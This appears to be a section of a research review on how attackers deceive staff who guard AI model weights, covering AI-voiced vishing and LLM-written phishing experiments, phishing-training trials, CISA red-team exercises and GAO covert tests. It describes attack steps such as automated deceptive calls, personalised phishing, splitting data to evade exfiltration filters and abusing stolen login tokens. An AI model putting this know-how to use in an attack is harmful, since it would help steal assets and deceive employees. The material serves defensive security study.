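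Participants rated the best AI voices, especially Sesame's, about as highly as human ones. How persuasive they found the caller predicted compliance better than any other factor measured, including whether the caller seemed human. This is consistent with the Arizona calls of 2017, in which a recorded human voice did not do significantly better than the synthetic speech of the time. If the caller's story matters more than the voice, a help-desk agent would do better to examine the story than to listen for signs of synthetic speech.

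These rates do not show how often a real call would succeed, because participants responded to recordings and transcripts and had nothing to lose. The Dutch survey suggests that people in this position underestimate how readily they would comply, which would make the rates too low. Counting "might comply" as compliance raises them, and it is unclear which error is larger. The scams also targeted private individuals. In the account scams, the caller posed as support staff, whereas an impostor who calls a help desk poses as the person who needs support.

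*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* describes a 2024 study that came closer to a real call. Its 240 participants spoke by phone with an AI system without knowing it was an AI. Many gave away sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. Afterwards, 63% described their first impression of the caller as positive. Software can therefore hold a deceptive conversation, not just read out a script.

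Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation rather than unusual persuasiveness. They estimate that a fraudster who paid callers US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while calls using three of the six AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. This difference matters less for the theft of model weights than for mass fraud, because an attacker seeking something that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce can afford to pay a skilled human caller. AI would still help such an attacker make many more attempts, or call in a language or accent that no one in the group can manage.

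### Recognising a synthetic or cloned voice

Participants in Heiding and colleagues' study suspected most callers of being AI, whether or not they were. They identified AI voices correctly about 70% of the time but recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. People who often used AI were no better at telling the difference than people who never did.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, asked 22 people to judge whether the voices in 16 short clips of scam calls were human or AI-generated. Half were AI-generated. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and most took five of the eight human clips for AI. They often relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained, and were often fairly confident when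 wrong. The clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the exact score may reflect those four voices. The general result is better supported, since Bhatti and colleagues cite a review of 56 studies that found people detect deepfakes inconsistently and often too poorly to be relied on.

Bhatti and colleagues' clips used generic voices that listeners had no reason to recognize. In a company, a call in the voice of someone the gatekeeper works with would be more worrying. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) explains that scammers can already combine a cloned familiar voice with a false caller ID from a trusted number. The gatekeeper might notice odd phrasing that a stranger would miss, or might be less guarded because the voice is familiar.

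An older experiment suggests how often a perfect imitation of a colleague's voice could succeed. Tu and colleagues describe a test in which female employees phoned 50 colleagues who knew them and got 32% to reveal their online banking usernames and passwords. The callers were who they claimed to be, so skill at detecting false voices would not have helped, and the colleagues needed a rule against giving passwords to anyone.

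### AI-written emails

The best evidence on targeted emails comes from a field experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) built a system that searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email based on the summary. The system used modest AI models that ran on the researchers' own machines, and each email cost about three cents. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote emails to 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Other employees received a generic email, written either by a person or by AI.

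About 10% of recipients clicked on the personalised AI emails, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because the web search had found nothing about most of the employees who received generic emails. Among employees with public information, roughly 5% to 7% clicked on the generic emails. On that basis, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

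The senior researcher's emails did much better than either, with 24 of 99 recipients clicking. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the rate for the AI emails. Seven minutes per person is too slow for an attack on thousands of people, but an attack on nine gatekeepers would take only about an hour.

The university had told all staff beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming and had given them training material, which probably reduced the number of clicks. The researchers also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, so the results don't show how many the filter would have blocked.

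Employees with the most public information clicked on the personalised AI emails least often, at about 6%, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. Many AI researchers have long public profiles, but these may not protect them. When the models had more material, they put slightly less of it into the email, and a better model might not have that weakness. Good personalisation does seem to lower suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that AI had written from people's public social media posts. Seven of the ten emails they found most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with only two of the ten they found least suspicious. However, the participants were giving opinions on the emails and did not receive them during their ordinary work.

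AI did as well as human experts in a smaller trial led by Fred Heiding, who also led the voice study. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, sent emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in research. The click rate was 12% for the control emails, 54% for those by human experts, 54% for those by AI alone and 56% for those AI wrote with a person's help. Each rate is based on few people, and none is a guide to the rate in a workplace. The comparison between AI and human writers is more informative. It conflicts with the German result, possibly because the two trials used different models and different human writers. Both used models older than the strongest ones now available, so human writers may since have lost any advantage they had.

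### The missing rate for trained gatekeepers

None of these experiments tested trained security staff who guard a single high-value asset. At Twente, Bullée and colleagues left out secretaries and support staff, whose jobs most resemble a gatekeeper's, to avoid disrupting the university's work. The people they tested were protecting their own computers and offices. An administrator who knows that foreign governments want the weights may be far more careful than a researcher with an office key.

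It would be a mistake to assume, without a test, that staff who control access to model weights would turn impostors away. The phone company agents in Lee and colleagues' experiment checked callers' identities as part of their job, and most of the calls still succeeded. But a company would presumably set stricter rules for an account that can read model weights than for a prepaid phone account.

A company could try to measure how often its own staff give way, but having few people to test makes this difficult. Suppose it has 12 cluster administrators, tests each of them once, and all 12 refuse. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^12, which is above 5% for any failure rate up to about 22%. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in five. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the company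 would need about 300 refusals and no failures, or 25 refusals from each administrator. Long before then, the administrators would have learned to expect the tests, so their refusals would be poor evidence of how they would treat a call they believed was real.

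## Whether training makes staff harder to deceive

Organisations usually respond to failure rates like these by training their staff, typically through a yearly course or "embedded" training, in which an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake. Researchers have tested both on tens of thousands of employees, almost always by email. Results range from a large benefit to slight harm, but in the large trials with a control group any benefit was small.

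### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most thorough trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw one of these:

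- a page of general tips
- a question-and-answer exercise about an example email
- a page of tips about the email they had just clicked on
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

Each employee received one email a month. The emails used ten different lures, and staff received them in one of four random orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of the training from the effect of the lure.

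The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which Ho and colleagues round to 2%. The choice of lure mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1.8% for a notice about a suspended Outlook account to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how often staff clicked on the vacation email. The rate was 31% in the control group and 30% to 32% in the trained groups. By the end of the trial, 56% of all staff had clicked on at least one email, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven and then clicked on the eighth.

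The 1.7-point effect is an average over the whole group, including people who had not yet clicked and so had never seen the training. The share of staff who had ever clicked rose steadily from 9.7% in the first month to 56% in the last, so only about 30% of people in the trained groups had seen a training page before a typical later email. If only those people benefited, their click rate fell by roughly five or six points.

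Staff also had to take a yearly online course that dealt largely with deception. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for more than a year, which suggests that the course did not help. Everyone had to take it, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison and could have missed a benefit that lasted for years. That seems unlikely, because earlier studies they review found that what people learn from such courses fades within one to five months.

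### Lessons and reminders

The embedded training achieved so little partly because few people read it. More than half of the sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Earlier laboratory studies had reported much better results, but their volunteers had set aside time for the training, 15 minutes in one case.

People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who received the exercise but did not finish it. For someone with a 13% chance of clicking, about the average in the trial, that would mean a drop to about 11%.

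The exercise may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to finish it, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. If careful people were more likely to finish training, those who completed the static pages should also have done better than those who left them unfinished, but they did not. However, finishing an exercise took more effort. Staff completed 33% of the general static pages and only 16% of the general exercises, so the people who finished exercises may have been more careful than those who finished static pages. To settle the question, a trial would have to require a randomly chosen group to finish the exercise.

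*Phishing in Organizations*, an earlier study from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found that embedded training could do harm. The researchers sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees at a large company over 15 months. Half the staff were eligible for a training page if they fell for one. That half took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half.

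The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the result does not show what compulsory training would do.

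In a second ETH study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tested which part of embedded training has an effect. They sent three emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Some employees who clicked received training, while others received only a warning of consequences if they failed again. Both groups improved compared with a control group, and the warning worked at least as well as the training. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the lesson. Even the most susceptible people they interviewed said that the training taught them nothing new.

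They also tried several ways to improve the training. Sending it the next day, when staff might have more time, worked as well as showing it immediately. Requiring the most susceptible employees to complete it brought no significant improvement, and rewarding staff for reporting suspicious emails had no observable benefit.

The second study covered only six weeks, so its more favourable result is consistent with training acting as a reminder that soon wears off. That could explain why a benefit vanished over 15 months in the first study, but not why the trained half did worse.

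### Where larger gains come from

The most favourable result from a large randomised trial comes from a US health company. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, sent about 11,000 employees two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart. A random half of those who fell for the first email immediately saw a message that explained the test and gave advice. Of this half, 40% fell for the second email, compared with 50% of those who saw no message. Among people who ignored the first email, some received a note a week later that congratulated them and asked them to report such emails in future. Of these, 20% fell for the second email, compared with 22% of those who ignored the first email but received no note.

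The ten-point improvement applies only to the 9% or so of staff who fell for the first email. Averaged over the whole workforce, the two improvements come to about 2.5 points, which is close to the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health. The follow-up email arrived only two weeks after the first, and Bender and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasted.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports a larger improvement after compulsory training. Throughout 2024, more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company received simulated phishing emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which the researchers attribute to the training.

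The study had no untrained group, however, and its 31 email templates varied widely in difficulty. One deceived 36% of recipients, while two deceived nobody. If the emails sent later in the year were slightly easier to spot, that could explain much of the drop. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday.

The researchers also point out that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. This is weaker evidence for training than it seems, because most people who make a mistake in a test like this don't repeat it, whether or not they are trained. In the first ETH study, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, although half the participants were not eligible for any training page.

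Another result from the holding company casts doubt on its introductory course. New employees had to pass a test on the course before they could use internal systems. During hiring periods, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the simulated emails, so they fell for them at least three times as often as their colleagues. Months of simulated emails may have made longer-serving staff more careful, but those staff also knew better what a genuine company email looked like.

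Mandatory training and punishment have had mixed results elsewhere. Bender and colleagues review a study of 5,416 employees at a US healthcare institution, where a mandatory course for frequent clickers did not speed up their improvement. In another study they review, a manufacturing company punished employees who fell for a simulated phishing email with a visit from the security team, temporary loss of access to the internal network, a mandatory written explanation and a possible bad performance review. Their failure rate on the next email was 25 percentage points lower than that of unpunished employees, but still about twice that of colleagues who had passed the first test. Punishment could also discourage people from admitting mistakes, which would delay the company's response to a real attack.

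In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a Norwegian hospital study from the first half of 2026, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues sent staff a questionnaire shortly before a simulated phishing email. One version included a message intended to make readers uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Of the people who answered that version, 44% clicked on the email, compared with 65% of those who answered the ordinary one. The groups contained only 32 and 34 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The intervention was also a prompt rather than training, so even a reliable effect would be little evidence of whether training courses work.

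### Warnings before a call or visit

Experiments at the University of Twente, which tested phone calls and visits, produced the largest improvements. In the visits, students asked researchers for office keys, and some of the researchers had been told beforehand how to recognise and respond to such deception. The university's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) reports a failure rate of 37.0% for this group, compared with 58.6% for those who weren't warned. In the phone experiment, a warning cut the rate from 40% to 17.2%.

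Besides the leaflet, people in the phone experiment received a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents. Bullée and colleagues found that only one of 11 people complied with the caller a week after this warning, but six of 11 did after two weeks, which was no better than the control group.

These groups were very small, and the one-week group's advantage over either of the others falls just short of statistical significance on an exact test, which suits such small numbers (*p* ≈ 0.06). Counting people who forgot the leaflet as controls may also have made the warning look more effective. The precise timing is therefore unreliable, although the general pattern agrees with earlier research on how knowledge fades. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée recommends regular training with new material, because repeating the same message may be useless or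 counterproductive.

Even a warning given just before a request sometimes fails. Bender and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stopped 290 people in a Dutch shopping district and asked for their email address and part of their bank account number. Those who had just received a leaflet telling them never to share such information disclosed it as often as everyone else.

The table below sets the main results side by side. A minus sign means that fewer people failed after the training or warning.

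| Study | Comparison group | Time before the test | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullée and colleagues, phone | 26 people | One week | −37 points |
| Bullée and colleagues, phone | 26 people | Two weeks | +8 points, could be chance |
| Yeng and colleagues | 34 people | Short | −21 points, could be chance |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | None | Repeated over a year | −4.3 points |
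| Bender and colleagues | Several thousand people | One to two weeks | −2.5 points |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3,950 people | A month or more | −1.7 points |
| Rozema and Davis | 462 people | Up to three months | +0.7 points, could be chance |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | About 7,400 people | Up to 15 months | +1.0 point |

The large improvements come from studies with few participants or no control group. Failure rates on the calls also started higher, which left more room for improvement. A warning can cut a 46% failure rate by 37 points, which is impossible when only 10% of people click to begin with. It may also be easier to teach people to refuse an unusual phone request than to avoid links, which most of them must open every day. Nobody has run a phone trial large enough to tell these explanations apart.

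Rozema and Davis's trial, which also tested the Phish Scale, is consistent with the San Diego result. They gave 12,049 people a compulsory course, with or without interactive exercises, within the three months before the email. The trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%. Because the control group had only 462 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two points to an increase of three and a half. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not one of 1.7 points.

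Their data also suggest that training may help more with difficult emails. Training lowered clicks on hard emails by nine to ten points more than on easy ones, partly because trained staff seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained staff did. The finding is worth testing again with a larger control group, since an attacker who wants model weights is unlikely to send an easy email.

If the effect of a warning fades, an organisation can show the warning when it is needed. In the first ETH study, some emails carried a short banner saying they looked suspicious. Staff took a dangerous action 998 times with the short banner and 2,994 times without any banner, a reduction of two-thirds. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. These figures probably overstate the banners' effect, because the company put them only on its simulated emails,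 and staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. A real system would also miss some attacks and flag some genuine emails. For a help desk, the closest equivalent would be a prompt on the agent's screen during a reset, which none of these trials tested.

### Training people to report

Refusing a request and reporting it are different skills. If a help-desk agent refuses a suspicious reset but tells nobody, the caller can try the next agent. An agent who has been deceived can still limit the damage by reporting the call.

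In the experiment by Bender and colleagues, the follow-up note raised the reporting rate from 7% to 10% and lowered the failure rate from 22% to 20% among people who had ignored the first email. Under the earlier formula, in which the first report ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success falls from 76% to 67%. Most of that improvement comes from the extra reports. The feedback did not significantly increase reporting among people who had fallen for the first email.

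Other attempts to increase reporting had less success. Rozema and Davis found reporting rates of 9.7% among trained staff and 8.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first ETH study, employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. But the comparison group included people who had only reported harmless emails, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

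That study is more informative about whether a company can use the reports of suspicious emails it already gets from staff. The researchers gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button in their email program. On average, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The reports were accurate 68% of the time, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Software sorted them first, leaving about one and a half emails a day for the IT department to check by hand. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and in the last five months their reports identified 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns.

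The ETH researchers estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people, between eight and 25 would report the email, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Their own figures support the five-minute claim only if the number of reports is near 25. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

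Reporting protects less against an attacker who contacts only a few gatekeepers. Office workers in the study who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails. If nine such people received the same email, the chance that at least one would report it would be 18% within five minutes, about 50% within half an hour, and 89% eventually. A phone call usually reaches one person at a time, so nobody else can report it before that person decides what to do. Reporting a call mainly protects the people the attacker would try next, if the company warns them in time.

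### Drilling a small group

The large trials tested nurses, shop workers, accountants and office staff, who received deceptive emails alongside many genuine ones. An AI company could train a few dozen cluster administrators or help-desk agents much more intensively. The ETH researchers say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies with very specialised IT staff.

Training may work better with such a group. The company could require everyone to take part, so nobody would leave after ten seconds. It could also teach one specific action, such as ending the call and ringing the employee back on a number from the company directory, which is easier than judging whether a caller sounds honest. *Social engineering* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 19 studies covering 23,146 participants and found that the effective interventions were relatively intensive and had a specific focus.

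Lain and colleagues concluded that people fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge, so expertise may not help much. In the first ETH study, office workers who used computers every day, including IT staff, did not fall for the phishing emails significantly less often than employees who rarely used computers. That comparison is imperfect, since people who rarely use a computer may also read fewer emails.

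Even highly trained professionals lose skills they seldom use. Bullée and colleagues cite a study of 192 pilots whose performance in a flight simulator declined significantly between six and 12 months after training. Gatekeepers might see a real pretext only once in several years, so they would need regular practice. The company could build this into ordinary work by requiring a callback for every reset. Agents would then repeat the correct action every day without having to recognise an attack.

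A convincing test of intensive training would randomly assign gatekeepers to receive either that training or the company's usual training. Testers who did not know which training each person had received would then approach both groups by phone and email, using equally difficult pretexts. They should record whether each person completed the required check and whether they reported the attempt, since a refusal alone might only mean the person was busy. Some participants should receive their first test after a week and others after three or six months, to measure how fast the effect fades without teaching people to expect a test.

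One company probably has too few gatekeepers to test whether training works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 40% to 17%, as in the Twente phone experiment, researchers would need about 60 people in each group. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% would take about 435 in each. Comparing different intervals would take even more. Several AI companies would have to run the same test and combine their results, or begin with help-desk agents, who outnumber cluster administrators.

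## What full red-team exercises and covert government tests find

Most of the trials described so far stop once an employee has clicked, reported or refused. A red-team exercise continues, because the testers have a goal inside the organisation and deceiving an employee is only one way to reach it. The most detailed public accounts come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests federal agencies and organisations that run essential services. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has covertly tested people who control dangerous materials or guard federal buildings.

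### How an exercise runs

An exercise usually begins when an organisation asks CISA for one. A few of the organisation's staff, whom CISA calls trusted agents, agree the main terms and choose the systems the red team should try to reach. They do not tell the security staff who monitor the network, because the exercise partly tests whether those staff notice the red team.

CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The trusted agents asked the red team to reach two specialised servers. The team searched more than three million internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it turned to the staff. It sent tailored emails to seven people, corresponded with some of them until they trusted the sender, and got two of the seven to run its software.

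From their computers, the team looked up who had administrative rights over an important internal server. The list included several ordinary employees, so the team emailed them too and deceived one. These employees were gatekeepers, although their accounts were supposed to be standard and the organisation may not have realised how much access they had.

The team used that employee's access to reach the server, and from there the domain controller, which checks logins for a whole network. Whoever controls it can impersonate any user. The team then reached computers connected to the two target servers. A request for a second login factor kept it out of one, and it ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

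In the final phase, the team carried out 13 deliberately conspicuous actions, such as creating administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Ten drew no response. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a computer, antivirus software deleted a file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA nevertheless considered the organisation's security mature.

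An exercise like this shows what happened at one organisation, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because the team chose people for their usefulness, changed its approach as it learned, and moved on once it had the access it needed. Two people out of seven is 29%, but even if the team had picked the seven at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 4% to 71%. The exercise is better evidence of what happens after employees are deceived. Here, a few deceived employees were enough for the team to take over the network, but not to get past the second login factor.

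### One kind of attack, two responses

In August 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about two exercises it ran at the same time with similar methods. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. CISA did not name the organisations, but Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* that one was in the government sector and the other in the water sector.

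*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team found a web application at the government organisation that still had its default password. The team used the application to email staff from a trusted internal address and gained control of four computers. It then used a badly configured system for issuing login certificates to pose as an administrator. It reached all its targets and read the email of the security operations centre (SOC) to see whether anyone had noticed. Security software had raised alerts, but the SOC did not act on them, and the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA revealed it.

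At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. The SOC isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the team's access. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the alerts were medium severity. The alerts at the government organisation were low and medium severity, so more urgent warnings alone don't explain the utility's faster response.

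CISA attributes the difference largely to how the two SOCs worked. The government organisation's tools produced thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious than the real alerts. Security teams can reduce false alarms by adjusting their tools so that routine activity doesn't trigger them. In *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, a security information service for the water sector, credits the utility's success partly to its knowledge of normal activity and says the success did not come from a bigger budget.

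The government organisation's analysts also lacked clear authority and written instructions. They once examined alerts that the red team had caused, could not work out who owned the affected system or what it did, and recorded them as a false alarm. They had no written procedure for escalating doubtful cases, so they tended to wait. The organisation had several SOCs with different tools, and none could see the others' alerts. The utility's analysts, by contrast, had the authority to act quickly. They investigated with engineering staff, and wiped and rebuilt the affected computers before returning them.

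Comparing two organisations cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. The lure was also harder for the government organisation's staff to spot, because the emails came from an internal address, but that would have had more effect on whether they clicked than on how the SOC handled the alerts afterwards.

CISA eventually took over both networks, but needed help at the utility. After the SOC had shut the team out, the utility's IT staff ran the team's software on a chosen computer, giving the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the first intrusion. The team then found a plain-text password for an account with excessive permissions, took control of the network and gained access to every employee's email. The SOC stopped the team again when it approached the systems that control the water equipment. Because the team had this help, the result shows that the utility's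 internal defences were weak, but not that a real attacker would have got past the SOC.

To copy one terabyte of model weights in twenty minutes, an attacker would need a steady connection of nearly seven gigabits per second and access to the files from the deceived employee's computer. But an attacker could steal a login in seconds. Neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen login tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in, so isolating the computer might not have locked out an attacker who had already copied one.

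The utility's quick response also depended on an alert triggered by malicious software. An impostor who persuades a help desk to reset an engineer's password can log in with a valid account and may not need to run anything suspicious on a company computer. A SOC that isolates an infected computer in two minutes might take much longer to notice such a login.

### Deceived staff and software flaws

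In a 2023 exercise at a federal agency, CISA's red team got in both through a software flaw and by deceiving an employee, CISA reported in 2024. The team broke into one part of the network through an unpatched web server and took over that part, but lacked the passwords to go further. Meanwhile, it emailed several employees who dealt with the public, and one of them ran the team's software. From that person's computer, the team found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive, and used the passwords to take over the main network.

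CISA thought a real attacker could probably have reached the main network from the web server eventually, for example by guessing weak passwords. So deceiving an employee may have saved time without being essential.

The agency had some of the same problems as the government organisation in the 2026 advisory. Its security software caught several of the team's tools, including the one in the first email, but analysts did not always review such alerts in their daily work. System administrators spent weeks investigating suspicious activity without the SOC's knowledge. After five months, CISA told the SOC about the exercise and began the planned second phase, working openly with the defenders. At that point, the agency still did not appear to be actively investigating the intrusion.

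CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes an exercise in which phishing failed. The red team emailed 13 people at an infrastructure organisation, and one replied and ran two malicious files. A technical control blocked both files and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then found a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server remotely, that an earlier security test had probably left behind. The organisation's own security staff had warned managers about outdated software on one of its web servers, but the managers accepted the risk.

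The defenders did better after CISA formally notified them of the vulnerable server. Over several weeks, they removed the red team from all but four machines, although the team still reached some of its targets. The trusted agents and the red team eventually agreed that the defenders should stand down so the exercise could continue.

Near the end, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. A filter probably blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded by splitting the data into smaller pieces. The organisation cut the connection only hours later. A limit on the size of each transfer would therefore be weak protection for model weights, and one on the total amount leaving the network would be harder to evade.

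| Exercise | How the team got in | What stopped or slowed the team |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Three deceived employees | A second login factor at one target and lack of time at the other |
| Federal agency, 2023 | An unpatched server and, separately, one deceived employee | Missing passwords, until the team found a file of them |
| Infrastructure organisation, reported in 2024 | A leftover web shell, after deception failed | Defenders, once CISA had reported the vulnerable server |
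| Government organisation, reported in 2026 | A default password, then emails from an internal address | Nothing kept it from its targets |
| Water utility, reported in 2026 | Three deceived employees, then access that the utility provided | Defenders, within about 20 minutes |

The team got into four of the five networks by deceiving employees, and in 2022 it found no other way in. But taking control of the network from one employee's computer always required a further weakness, such as an exposed password or an account with too many permissions. An AI company can look for those weaknesses without knowing how often its staff would be deceived.

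The employees in these exercises opened links or files, but nobody asked them to grant access. Tests of British banks, insurers and other financial firms offer more direct evidence about help desks. The Bank of England and other UK regulators run the testing programme, called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attacks. The latest annual report on its findings came out in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

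According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the findings, testers exploited help desks that did little or nothing to authenticate the people contacting them, and employees who fell for phishing or kept passwords in unprotected places. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes a similar CBEST finding, that testers could manipulate staff into revealing passwords or login codes, often using information that employees had shared on social media.

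These findings identify weaknesses but do not show how many help desks had them. But if help desks at some closely regulated financial firms fail to authenticate callers, an AI company should not assume that its own help desk does better.

### Fake companies and forged licences

The GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested a control that resembles access approval at an AI company. A US buyer of dangerous radioactive material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has an agreement with the NRC to issue licences. An impostor can try to deceive the official who issues the licence or the supplier who relies on it.

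In a test the GAO reported in 2007, its investigators invented a company, applied to the NRC and received a genuine licence within 28 days, without a visit from an inspector. They then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them devices containing radioactive material. The investigators also applied to Maryland as another fake company, but withdrew when an official said the state would inspect the premises first.

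The devices in the 2007 test would together have held a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. International guidelines rank radioactive sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5, and a category 3 source can cause permanent injury. The GAO's main concern was that someone could collect enough material for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it.

The NRC tightened its licensing checks, and in 2016 the GAO reported on another test with three fake companies. Regulators refused to license two of them but licensed the third because they accepted its assurances without examining key parts of its story. Investigators then got suppliers to commit to selling them category 3 quantities of radioactive material that added up to a category 2 quantity.

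In 2022, the GAO reported a test of the suppliers alone. Its investigators forged licences for shell companies and used them to buy category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two suppliers. Both suppliers shipped the material, and the investigators refused the deliveries so that it would go back safely.

The GAO proposed that suppliers confirm each category 3 licence with the regulator that issued it, as they already had to for categories 1 and 2. This would have exposed the altered licence in the 2007 test and the forged ones in 2022, however convincing they looked. It would not have exposed a genuine licence issued to a fake company, because the regulator would have confirmed it. To avoid issuing such licences, regulators need to check applicants more closely, for example through the inspection that Maryland planned. Several suppliers could also each confirm a licence and still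 sell its holder too much in total, unless someone tracks the combined sales.

The same reasoning applies to access approvals. Suppose a cluster administrator receives a forwarded message in which a manager seems to approve someone's access to model weights. Anyone can forge such a message, so the administrator should look up the approval in the company's own system or contact the manager separately. But if an impostor has already deceived the manager, the approval is genuine and this check will only confirm it. The manager therefore also needs a way to verify the original request.

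### Guards at federal buildings

The GAO has also tested the contract guards who screen visitors to federal buildings. In 2009, it reported that investigators had carried bomb components past guards at all ten high-security buildings they tried. In 2024, investigators tried 27 times to bring in a prohibited item such as a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and the guards missed it about half the time. With so few tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

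These are among the few published failure rates for guards, but they do not measure how guards respond to a pretext. The investigators did not need a false story to get in, and the guards' mistake was to overlook a concealed object. At a data centre, the results are more relevant to someone smuggling a recording device in or a storage drive out than to someone posing as a technician.

### From these tests to AI companies

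CISA's findings about how security teams work probably apply to AI companies better than its technical findings do. In several exercises, CISA exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's system for managing logins and office computers, but companies generally train large AI models on Linux clusters. Some faults were also old. The organisation CISA tested in 2022 had not changed one critical password for more than a decade, which is impossible at a company founded five years ago. But any large company's SOC has to distinguish real alerts from false ones, find out who owns an affected system, and know when it may shut that system down.

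Authority to act may matter even more at an AI company, because isolating a training cluster costs far more than isolating an office computer. In the exercise reported in 2024, the defenders could have fully removed the red team only by shutting down a critical server, which would have interrupted hundreds of other systems. An analyst who suspects an intruder during an expensive training run faces a similar choice, and may hesitate unless the company has already decided who can stop the run.

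The radioactive-materials tests are less comparable because suppliers earn money from each sale and routinely deal with strangers. A cluster administrator gains nothing from approving a false request and can ask colleagues whether the requester is genuine. A cloud provider's support desk is more like the suppliers, since its agents also serve customers they have never met.

CISA's results are hard to generalise because, outside the federal government, it tests only organisations that ask. Those organisations may take security more seriously than most, in which case typical organisations would do worse than CISA's reports suggest. The one tested in 2022 seemed more serious than most, since it already ran regular tests of its own. But some may volunteer because they suspect a problem, which would bias the results in the other direction.

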